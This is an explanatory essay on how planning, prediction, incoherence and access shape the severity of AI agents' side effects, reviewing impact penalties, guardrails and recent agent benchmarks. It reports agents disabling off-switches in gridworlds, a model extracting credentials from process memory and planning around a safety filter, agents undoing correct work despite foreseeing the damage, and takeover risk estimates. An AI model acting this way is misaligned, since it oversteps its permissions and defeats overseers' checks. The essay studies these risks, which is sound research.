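A charge that lasts as long as the damage doesn't have this weakness. If the designers subtract 4 for each day of diverted running, the plant's 14 units a day are worth only 10 to the program, the same as normal running, so diversion never makes up for the 5 days of lost production, however long the horizon. The charge has to be high enough, though. At 3 a day, the program would still choose the diversion if its horizon exceeded 55 days.

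The expected charge also depends on prediction. A one-off charge of 400 should be enough to prevent the diversion at both 30 and 100 days. But if the program's model puts the chance of the wetland drying out at only 10 percent, the expected charge is 40, and a program with a 30-day horizon diverts the river. If a better model raises the probability to 90 percent, the expected charge is 360 and the program leaves the river alone at both horizons. For a given charge, a program that predicts the harm more accurately causes less of it. With a better model, the program could also find a diversion that spares the wetland and choose that instead.

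Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a related method from their earlier work, which limits how much task performance an agent may give up to reduce side effects. If the hydroelectric program may give up 20 percent of its best possible output, normal running stays within the limit only for planning horizons up to about 47 days. With a limit of 29 percent, it stays within the limit at any horizon. They advise against the method for safety-critical harms because it still gives the task priority.

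### A penalty without a list of harms

These charges all require someone to have thought of the wetland. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that doesn't. Their idea is that an action with a large impact usually changes how well an agent could pursue many goals, including goals that have nothing to do with its task. Broken factory equipment, for instance, can no longer make any of the products it used to make. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the ordinary reward $R$ with

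$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Each $R_i$ is an auxiliary reward function used only to measure the agent's impact. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted optimally for $R_i$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing, the denominator puts the change on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 4, 10 and 14 after pushing a crate into a corner. The total change is 12 out of 40, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent loses about 0.2 of reward.

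Every $Q$ in the formula is a forecast, so the penalty needs good prediction. At each step, the method compares acting with doing nothing from that point, which is also a forecast. The researchers chose this comparison over two simpler baselines. Comparing with the starting state would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. If the baseline were a world where the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would do best to collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have done anyway.

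The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down can pursue almost nothing afterwards, so disabling its off-switch counts as a large gain on nearly every auxiliary goal. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could disable the switch without a penalty.

A simple off-switch example also shows what look-ahead contributes. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the auxiliary goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch at the second step. The difference is 1. If the agent instead uses a model to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice, it is still running in the branch where it disabled the switch and shut down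 in the other, so the difference is about 250.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds, each lasting up to 20 steps. The possible side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A standard learner caused the first three. The version that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. The version without a model failed only on the off-switch, for the reason just given. The agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions, though as few as five were enough in one of the gridworlds.

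Other versions had the same perfect model and nine-step horizon but different scoring rules. The one that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. The one that measured its effects against never having acted put the vase back on the belt, and the one that measured them against the starting state blocked the pallet. In these experiments, look-ahead was necessary to avoid one of the harms but not enough without the right penalty.

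The gridworlds were tiny, and the agents could observe everything in them. If a car's model doesn't record whether pedestrians are wet, none of its auxiliary goals can depend on that, and splashing them by driving through a puddle incurs no penalty. The penalty's strength is also a problem, since small values of $\lambda$ let side effects through, while an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal. The researchers speculated that a few auxiliary goals related to the task might work in larger settings.

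### Constraints on planners and predictors that do not act

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) puts prediction at the centre of an agent's design. The agent plans with a world model, and a separate cost module scores the predicted results. Part of the cost module is fixed, so training cannot change it. LeCun has since argued that designers could put safety constraints there, which every plan the agent carries out would have to satisfy. With this design, the hydroelectric program would discard any plan that it predicts will dry out the wetland, however much electricity the plan yields.

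This is an advantage over hoping that a system learned the right habits in training, because the constraint also applies to situations that training never covered. However, the constraint is only as good as the predictions, and a planner searches for high-scoring plans, including those whose harm the model fails to predict. Suppose 500 harmful plans would score higher than the best harmless one, and the model has an independent 1 percent chance of failing to predict the harm in each. The chance that at least one passes as safe is about 99 percent, and if one does, the planner will choose a harmful plan. If the model fails to predict only one harm in 10,000, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Prediction of side effects therefore has to improve along with the search for plans. Being good at a task doesn't guarantee this, since the delivery robot can plan its route but can't predict what its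 wheels do to the floor.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. The system builds theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One proposed use is as a guardrail on other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold set by people.

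This design separates the two quantities in the hydroelectric formula. The predictor supplies $q$, and people decide how much it matters. People still have to ask about the right harms and track the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent risk just below a threshold of 1 percent, the chance of at least one harm is about 87 percent. The guardrail also has to predict the actions of an agent that may be more capable than the systems people have tested it on.

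### Whether agents use the foresight available to them

Both designs rely on the system to look ahead when it can and to use what it finds, which current language-model agents often fail to do. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator for trying actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes in a puzzle game, navigating a house and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

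With the simulator available, six of the nine models had a lower average success rate, one stayed the same and two improved slightly. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent when it used the simulator in nearly every task, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to 48 percent with use in about a fifth of tasks. When the researchers required models to simulate before acting, average results fell further. Models often repeated simulations without making progress, misread the results, or used the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing alternatives. More simulator calls generally correlated with lower success, probably in part because models called it more often when they were already stuck.

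One exception was GPT-5, whose success on the frozen lake rose from 77 to 89 percent. This suggests that a stronger model can use simulation to avoid a mistake it can't undo. But Qian and colleagues measured only task success, not damage to anything else, and they tested no Claude or Gemini models. GPT-5 is also several versions behind the models in the newer studies below. Qian and colleagues' results show that an accurate world model can be useless to an agent that hasn't learned when to consult it, but they don't show how much of this problem remains in newer models.

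Agents also overlook information in front of them. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 percent. In over 90 percent of runs on AppWorld, which covers everyday chores such as managing email, agents saw documentation of a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent.

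The researchers checked whether agents left a planted solution alone because they suspected a trap or preferred to do their own work. They had another model classify the reasoning of agents that had seen the solution without using it, and these agents typically did not mention it. Agents did use the solution when it appeared in their instructions instead, so they were able to understand it.

More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 percent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 percent at its highest, while on AppWorld the rate stayed near zero. Engländer and colleagues tested helpful information rather than warnings, which might attract more attention. Even so, an agent that ignores a file containing the answer to its task could plausibly also ignore a comment that another team depends on the database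 it is about to delete.

### Foreseeing a harm and causing it anyway

An agent may also correctly describe the harm an action would do and take the action anyway. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with CAVE-Bench, a benchmark of 365 tasks in which someone or something falsely blames an agent's correct work for a later problem. The agent has evidence that supports its work but can't get the facts that would settle the matter, and the accusation doesn't say what to change. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts.

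In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a certificate setting for a fault on a website. The setting was properly approved, and the site needs it for secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acknowledged that removing the setting would disable those connections and that no replacement certificate was available, but removed it anyway. To measure the harm, the researchers replayed 60 connections to the site without the setting, and all of them failed. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

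Across 14 models, the share of runs that ended in damage ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. Damage was much less common in runs where the model noticed the evidence. Sonnet 5 cited the evidence before making any change in 93 percent of its runs, and 8 percent of those ended in damage. The published shares imply a damage rate of about 73 percent in its other runs, although there were few of them. MiniMax-M2.7 caused damage in 19 percent of runs even when it made full use of the evidence. This comparison doesn't prove that noticing the evidence prevented the damage, since an agent that has already accepted the blame is less likely to cite evidence against it.

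The severity of damage varied less between models than how often they caused it. In runs where a model caused damage, the average proportion of later events that failed was about 50 percent for Sonnet 5, 68 percent for Claude Opus 5, 82 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84 percent for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B. These figures are each model's average harm divided by its share of damaging runs.

The models also did damage for different reasons. In 95 percent of its damaging runs, Qwen-3.5-9B accepted the blame without making full use of the evidence. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, 59 percent of damaging runs came after the agent had made full use of the evidence. The more reliable models seem to avoid much of the damage that comes from overlooking evidence, so a larger share of their remaining damage happens despite it. However, having evidence that the work was correct differs somewhat from predicting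 harm, and the benchmark covers only false accusations. Some agents may have deferred to a person who appeared to be in charge.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines a model's internal activity during similar behaviour. The company's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When early versions of the model broke rules or crossed boundaries, features related to danger or rule-breaking were often active.

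In one session, the model needed credentials to sign a code change and told the user it had none. The user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature related to security risks became active when the search began and grew stronger as it continued. In another session, a safety filter blocked a dangerous permission setting. The model agreed with the block, then planned a way around it while features related to policy violations and secrecy were active.

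Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model in the first session knew its actions were wrong, only that it represented them as risky. In the second session, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced a description of the workaround as legitimate. The findings come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the behaviour is much less frequent and less severe in the final one. They still show that a model can represent an action as a violation and take it anyway.

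Anthropic also tested what stops the model from taking destructive actions, by cutting off real sessions just before such an action and having the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take the action when it first reasoned in writing, apparently because this made the risks more prominent. This is the most direct recent evidence here that thinking ahead reduces harm. In the session with the credentials, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model stop and refuse. In some other settings, moderately amplifying such features made the misbehaviour more frequent, and only stronger amplification suppressed it. So the same knowledge of a danger can make an action more or less likely, depending on how strongly the model represents it.

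Developers can also intervene from outside the model when an agent gives evidence too little weight. Mao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 a written rule against undoing verified work without new evidence that they could check. With the same models and tools, the share of damaging runs fell from 42 to 13 percent. The agents also overlooked evidence less often, so the rule did more than improve how they weighed it. A gate that blocked irreversible actions whenever the session showed signs of a false confession or of ignored evidence brought the share down to 11 percent.

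Better prediction helps the hydroelectric program avoid a side effect only if its objective also penalizes that side effect. With a 30-day horizon, a better world model raised the program's confidence in the diversion from 70 to 90 percent, which was enough to make it divert the river for an expected gain of 15 units. Suppose the same improvement also raises its estimated probability that the wetland will dry out from 10 to 90 percent. Without a penalty for losing the wetland, the program still diverts the river. With a one-off penalty of 17 or more, it leaves the river alone.

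## The case that long tasks fail through incoherence rather than planning

The hydroelectric program dries out the wetland because it follows one objective consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, expects highly capable AI systems to fail instead through mistakes that serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this idea on language models. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If most failures on long tasks are accidents of this kind, the harm an agent does depends more on how many steps it takes than on how far ahead it plans.

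### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. His evidence was a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also reports. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, those ranked smarter were also ranked less coherent.

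The survey is a poor guide to harm. A large company whose departments work against one another can still pollute a river. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that coherence in the raters' sense seems unrelated to an entity's ability to harm others. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the original theory, recommends asking instead how much influence a system exerts on its environment.

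Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model does not start out as an optimiser, and only a tiny fraction of the ways such a complicated system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective. RobertM replies that only a tiny fraction of possible behaviours amount to writing grammatical English, yet language models do it very well because training pushes them towards it. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that developers have to work hard for every useful property. He asks whether that work will first produce models that pursue a goal reliably or models that have the right goal, which only experiments can answer.

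### Splitting error into bias and variance

In the experiments, a model attempts the same task many times, and its error is split into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average.

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

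Incoherence is 0 for a model that makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 for a model whose results scatter but are right on average.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise as the model improves. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01 has a total error of 0.10 and an incoherence of 0.1. If its successor has a squared bias of 0.01 and the same variance, total error falls to 0.02 but incoherence rises to 0.5. The successor is just as erratic as the old model, but variance makes up more of its total error because it has less bias.

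For software tasks, the researchers applied the formula to unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code either passes or fails. If an agent passes a test in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. These sum to an error of $1-p$, so incoherence on that test is $p$. By this measure, an agent that passes in 90 percent of runs is more incoherent than one that passes in 20 percent.

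Over many tests, incoherence depends on where the failures occur, so two agents that both fail 10 percent of the time can have different scores. An agent that always passes the same nine tests out of ten and always fails the tenth has an incoherence of 0, while one that passes each of the ten in 90 percent of runs has an incoherence of 0.9.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, two benchmarks of academic knowledge, and questionnaires on topics such as whether they would accept being switched off. They also attempted the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt. Hägele and colleagues collected 30 samples per question or task,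 or 15,000 software runs per model.

Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every model on every type of task. Questions that require more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers took each model's attempts at the same question and split them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy differed little between the halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

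Instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So the link between length and incoherence applies mainly to attempts that run long without that instruction. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that written reasoning made Claude Mythos Preview less likely to take a destructive action.

At least for software tasks, the main result is more informative than one LessWrong commenter suggested. The commenter called it trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But if longer tasks lowered the pass rate on every test from 90 to 70 percent, incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. In the experiments, error and incoherence both rose with the number of actions. This suggests that failures on short tasks are concentrated in tests that a model fails nearly every time, while failures on long tasks are spread over tests that it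 sometimes passes.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models also tended to become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

Model size had its clearest effect in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They let each network take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, each network always output its most probable prediction, so the variance reflects differences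 between starting points and does not measure variation between repeated runs from the same point.

Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, as theory predicts. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. For the successor model in the example above, averaging 32 answers would cut incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. Agents can rarely use this method on their actions, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

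### What the measure leaves out

RobertM mainly objects that the paper defines "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but draws conclusions that depend on its everyday meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is above 99.9 percent, although it almost never goes wrong, and he sees no reason why it could not pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. He also notes that a model can fail consistently because it lacks an ability, which the measure counts as bias even though the model has no wrong goal.

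Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model in this example would be in a much better position than a biased one, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. He added that a model that deceives people to reach its own outcome would count as biased, because it would reach that outcome consistently. He apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, and revised it to say throughout that incoherence refers only to the make-up of errors.

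His point about deception settles how to classify such a model, but testers would still have to detect it, and RobertM argues that a deceptive model could look friendly and incoherent for as long as people are measuring it.

In the comments, one of the paper's researchers proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they measured. The team did not study whether the errors within a single run fit together. This gap matters for side effects. Suppose the hydroelectric program has a 30-day horizon, and its estimated chance of success varies between runs around the 0.857 threshold. If it diverts the river in one run out of ten, the fate of the wetland has an incoherence of 0.9, even though each diversion is a competent plan that serves the program's objective from start to finish.

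One commenter made a better argument for the paper's conclusion. A system that is very good at finding the best plan for achieving a wrong goal should choose much the same plan each time, so its failures should be consistent. Varied failures are therefore some evidence that the system isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal. This argument is reasonable when one plan is clearly best for the system, but weak near a threshold, where small differences in the model's reasoning are enough to change the plan.

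Another LessWrong critic questioned whether the experiments show anything about the models themselves. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that long arguments can support. Short attempts at such a question would agree and long ones would differ, no matter who was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the question itself would cause the difference. The critic accepts that length and incoherence are correlated. That correlation may be enough for someone deploying an agent, because an agent that has already taken far more steps than usual is less predictable, whatever the cause.

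### Slips over many steps

Length can make harm likely even if an agent never forms a harmful plan. If each step has an independent chance $s$ of a slip, the chance of at least one slip in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of slipping at each step has about a 9.5 percent chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps and about a 99.3 percent chance in 5,000. To keep the risk at 9.5 percent over 5,000 steps, the agent would need a slip rate fifty times lower. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten slips, about 39 percent of its 5,000-step runs would still contain at least one unrepaired slip.

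In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long.

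Later analyses, including one by Ord himself, concluded that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves behind these analyses can't show this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks have a slip rate of 0.2 percent per step and the other half 2 percent, the average rate among runs that have not yet failed is 1.1 percent at the start but about 0.45 percent after 100 steps. The average falls because most runs of the difficult tasks have failed by then, even though the risk per step within each task stays the same.

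Zhao used how often two runs of the same task both succeed to estimate how the risk of failure changes. For five frontier models in an earlier release of METR's data, the result is evidence against a constant or falling risk. But it depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a later release it also depends on how the human completion times were obtained. Zhao adds that the pattern could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

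The same data also give a reason for caution about the hot mess theory. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. So an agent's success seems to depend heavily on the task, and less on luck in a particular run. But these figures include tasks that agents always complete, so they don't show what share of the failures is consistent.

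Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied slips more directly by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the steps accumulated, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

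Slips therefore probably cluster, which changes how harm is distributed. One agent might make one slip in every run, while another might make ten slips in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Both average one slip per run, but the second agent's bad runs are likely to be much worse, because ten slips in the same run can add up to damage that no single slip would cause.

### From incoherence to severity

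Incoherence doesn't measure how bad an error is. An agent that leaves a typo in every report has an incoherence of 0, while an agent that deletes a customer database in 1% of runs has an incoherence of 0.99 on whether the database survives. On SWE-bench, a run that fails every test because of a small bug scores the same as one that fails them all by deleting the whole project.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency separately from the harm it does. One score records whether the agent succeeds or fails consistently at the same task. Another covers only the runs in which the agent broke a rule, and rates the damage as low, medium or high. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining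 1 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common for agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic.

Longer tasks can also make accidents more severe as well as more frequent. Suppose a company permanently loses its records only if an agent deletes both the original and the backup, and each deletion has an independent 0.01 percent chance of happening at each step. The agent loses both copies in about one run in 10,000 when a task has 100 steps, but in about 15 percent of runs when it has 5,000. Making the task 50 times as long makes permanent loss more than 1,500 times as likely. This involves no planning, although the agent must be capable enough for people to give it the longer task.

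The company can protect itself against such accidents by keeping three backups instead of one, which lowers the chance of losing every copy over 5,000 steps to about 2.4 percent. Backups help much less against an agent that deletes data to free disk space for its task, because that agent has a reason to delete every copy it finds. An agent that slips by accident also has no motive to hide the damage or prevent repairs. With the same tools and number of steps, incoherent failures should therefore usually be less severe than planned ones, though a single irreversible slip can do as much harm as a planned failure.

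The hot mess theory is also more compatible with the case for rising severity than it first appears. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people want. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which have clear right answers. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the second part will come to dominate the error as more capable models eliminate the rest.

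Side effects mostly belong to this second part, including those of the puddle car and the hydroelectric program. The theory is therefore mainly an argument against the idea that capable systems will consistently pursue goals nobody trained into them. It applies well to slips during long tasks, but less well to agents that keep working past obstacles for hours, as some did in 2026.

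## The case that access, autonomy and scale decide how bad side effects get

An agent that deletes the wrong folder on an isolated test computer destroys nothing that anyone needs. If it runs the same command on a machine that controls a power grid, it may cut off a city's electricity. The agent's world model, planning horizon and error rate are the same in both cases. This suggests that severity depends mainly on what people connect an AI system to, how closely they supervise it and how many copies they run.

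### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a broad version of this view. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

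"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that AI's impact should be judged by studying its power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than its intelligence. For example, the hydroelectric program with a perfect model and a 30-day horizon dries out the wetland if it controls the river gates, but if it can only print a recommendation, an engineer can refuse to follow it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* forecast of very rapid progress, objects that this distinction obscures more than it clarifies. It argues that intelligence may be hard to define at the margins, but so is size, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a reasonable defence of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't affect the narrower point about severity, because even a brilliant planner needs access to something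 before it can damage it.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic makes a related argument in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company considers this its best-aligned model so far, yet believes it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, despite being more careful, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

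Suppose a new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, but its owner moves it from a test machine to live servers, where each failure does 20 times as much harm. Expected harm per run quadruples. If the owner had left the new model on the test machine and the harm per failure there had stayed the same, expected harm would have fallen by 80 percent.

Anthropic gives three ways in which greater capability raises risk:

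- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad goal or misunderstands a request.
- It often chooses methods that are less intuitive to an ordinary user, which makes casual oversight harder.
- People can usually get good work out of it with more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to watch it less closely.

Only the last of these is mainly about deployment. The harm a failing model can do depends partly on its planning ability, but also on skills that don't require planning further ahead, such as cybersecurity, which Anthropic singles out. Planning also contributes to unintuitive methods, because a system that searches more plans is more likely to find one no person would have considered. These methods make side effects more severe because the damage goes unnoticed for longer.

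In tests that separate a model's decisions from its abilities, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The company therefore attributes Mythos Preview's added risk to its greater capabilities and the new uses they make possible. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes, and readers would need that estimate to choose between the planning and access explanations.

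Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives a slightly different list. Redwood, an AI safety group, is mainly concerned with models that deliberately deceive and work against their developers, whereas Anthropic also includes honest misunderstandings.

| How greater capability raises risk | Who lists it | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training is more likely to produce a model that secretly works against its developers | Redwood Research | Hidden reasoning, and training on long tasks |
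| A model that goes wrong can do more damage | Anthropic and Redwood Research | Planning and other skills |
| People find the model's methods harder to follow | Anthropic | Planning, and how carefully people check |
| People use the model more, with more tools and less supervision | Anthropic and Redwood Research | Deployment |

Redwood also roughly estimates the risk if developers make no special effort to handle hidden misalignment. It guesses that AI systems that triple the pace of AI research pose a risk as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. This rises to about 5 percent for systems that speed research up tenfold, and to 25 percent for systems that can just about automate it completely. Each guess assumes a particular combination of capabilities, other properties and access, so the hundredfold increase doesn't show what would happen if capability rose and access stayed the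 same.

### Many copies and coupled systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that people need years of training and can't be copied, whereas anyone with enough computing power can replicate an AI system, run it around the clock and retrain it quickly. A person's bad habit affects one person's work, but one faulty update can change the behaviour of every copy of an AI system at once. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours after its owner released an untested update.

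Suppose 40 copies of the hydroelectric program run the 40 plants that supply all of a region's electricity, and the region has enough reserve power to replace four plants. The copies have the same model and horizon, so under the same conditions they all divert their rivers on the same day. For five days the region has a tenth of the power it needs. If the operators had staggered the diversions so that no more than four plants were idle at a time, nobody would have lost power. The programs plan equally well in both cases, and the same number of wetlands dry out.

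When many copies of an agent are running, consistent errors are more dangerous than independent ones. If each of 10,000 copies independently makes a certain mistake on one day in a thousand, about ten copies make it on a typical day. If a shared flaw triggers the mistake in every copy on the same one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but all 10,000 fail together. Incoherence therefore makes a single agent harder to rely on but partly protects a large fleet, because the copies are less likely to fail at the same time.

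The effects of an action can also spread through systems whose only connection is that they react to one another. A well-documented example is the "flash crash" in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

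The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. The fall spread from futures to individual shares, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 percent away from their value moments earlier. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. US prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, so the program was at most one of several causes.

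The selling program had no meaningful world model and did no planning. It caused harm because it was connected to a market where other automated systems responded within fractions of a second. Better prediction would probably have helped, because the firm wanted a good price, and a forecast of the program's own effect on the market would have been a reason to sell more slowly.

### Slow losses of human influence

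Some large-scale harm might happen without an accident. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. If AI replaces most human labour, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens.

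These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence regulation and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People might still become wealthier in absolute terms, so the usual economic statistics could look healthy. The result would be about as severe as possible on the measures used here, because it would affect everyone, be very hard to undo and go unnoticed for a long time.

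No single AI system has to seek power or plan far ahead for this to happen. The harm also doesn't fit the formula that multiplies runs, rate and average severity, because people lose almost no influence when AI replaces one clerk but a great deal when it replaces most workers. Capability still matters. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, and they expect more capable systems to follow bad incentives more effectively. Earlier technologies automated much narrower tasks, so the argument has no close historical test.

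### Whether capability brings access with it

Access is partly a result of capability, which is the main objection to explaining severity by access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more powerful tools and less frequent supervision than earlier models because it had proved so reliable. Redwood Research expects companies to run powerful AI systems autonomously and on a massive scale because doing so will be very productive. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose to competitors that don't.

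If more capable models are given more access, comparing two models with identical tools measures only part of capability's effect on severity. Suppose an old model's average side effect on a test machine takes one hour to repair and a new model's takes two. The company trusts the new model enough to move it to live servers, where its average side effect takes 40 hours to repair. The new model adds one hour to the average repair if access stays the same, but 39 hours once the move to live servers is counted. An engineer deciding which permissions to grant needs the first figure, and someone forecasting total harm needs the second.

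How readily people grant access is disputed. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they give safety as a major reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

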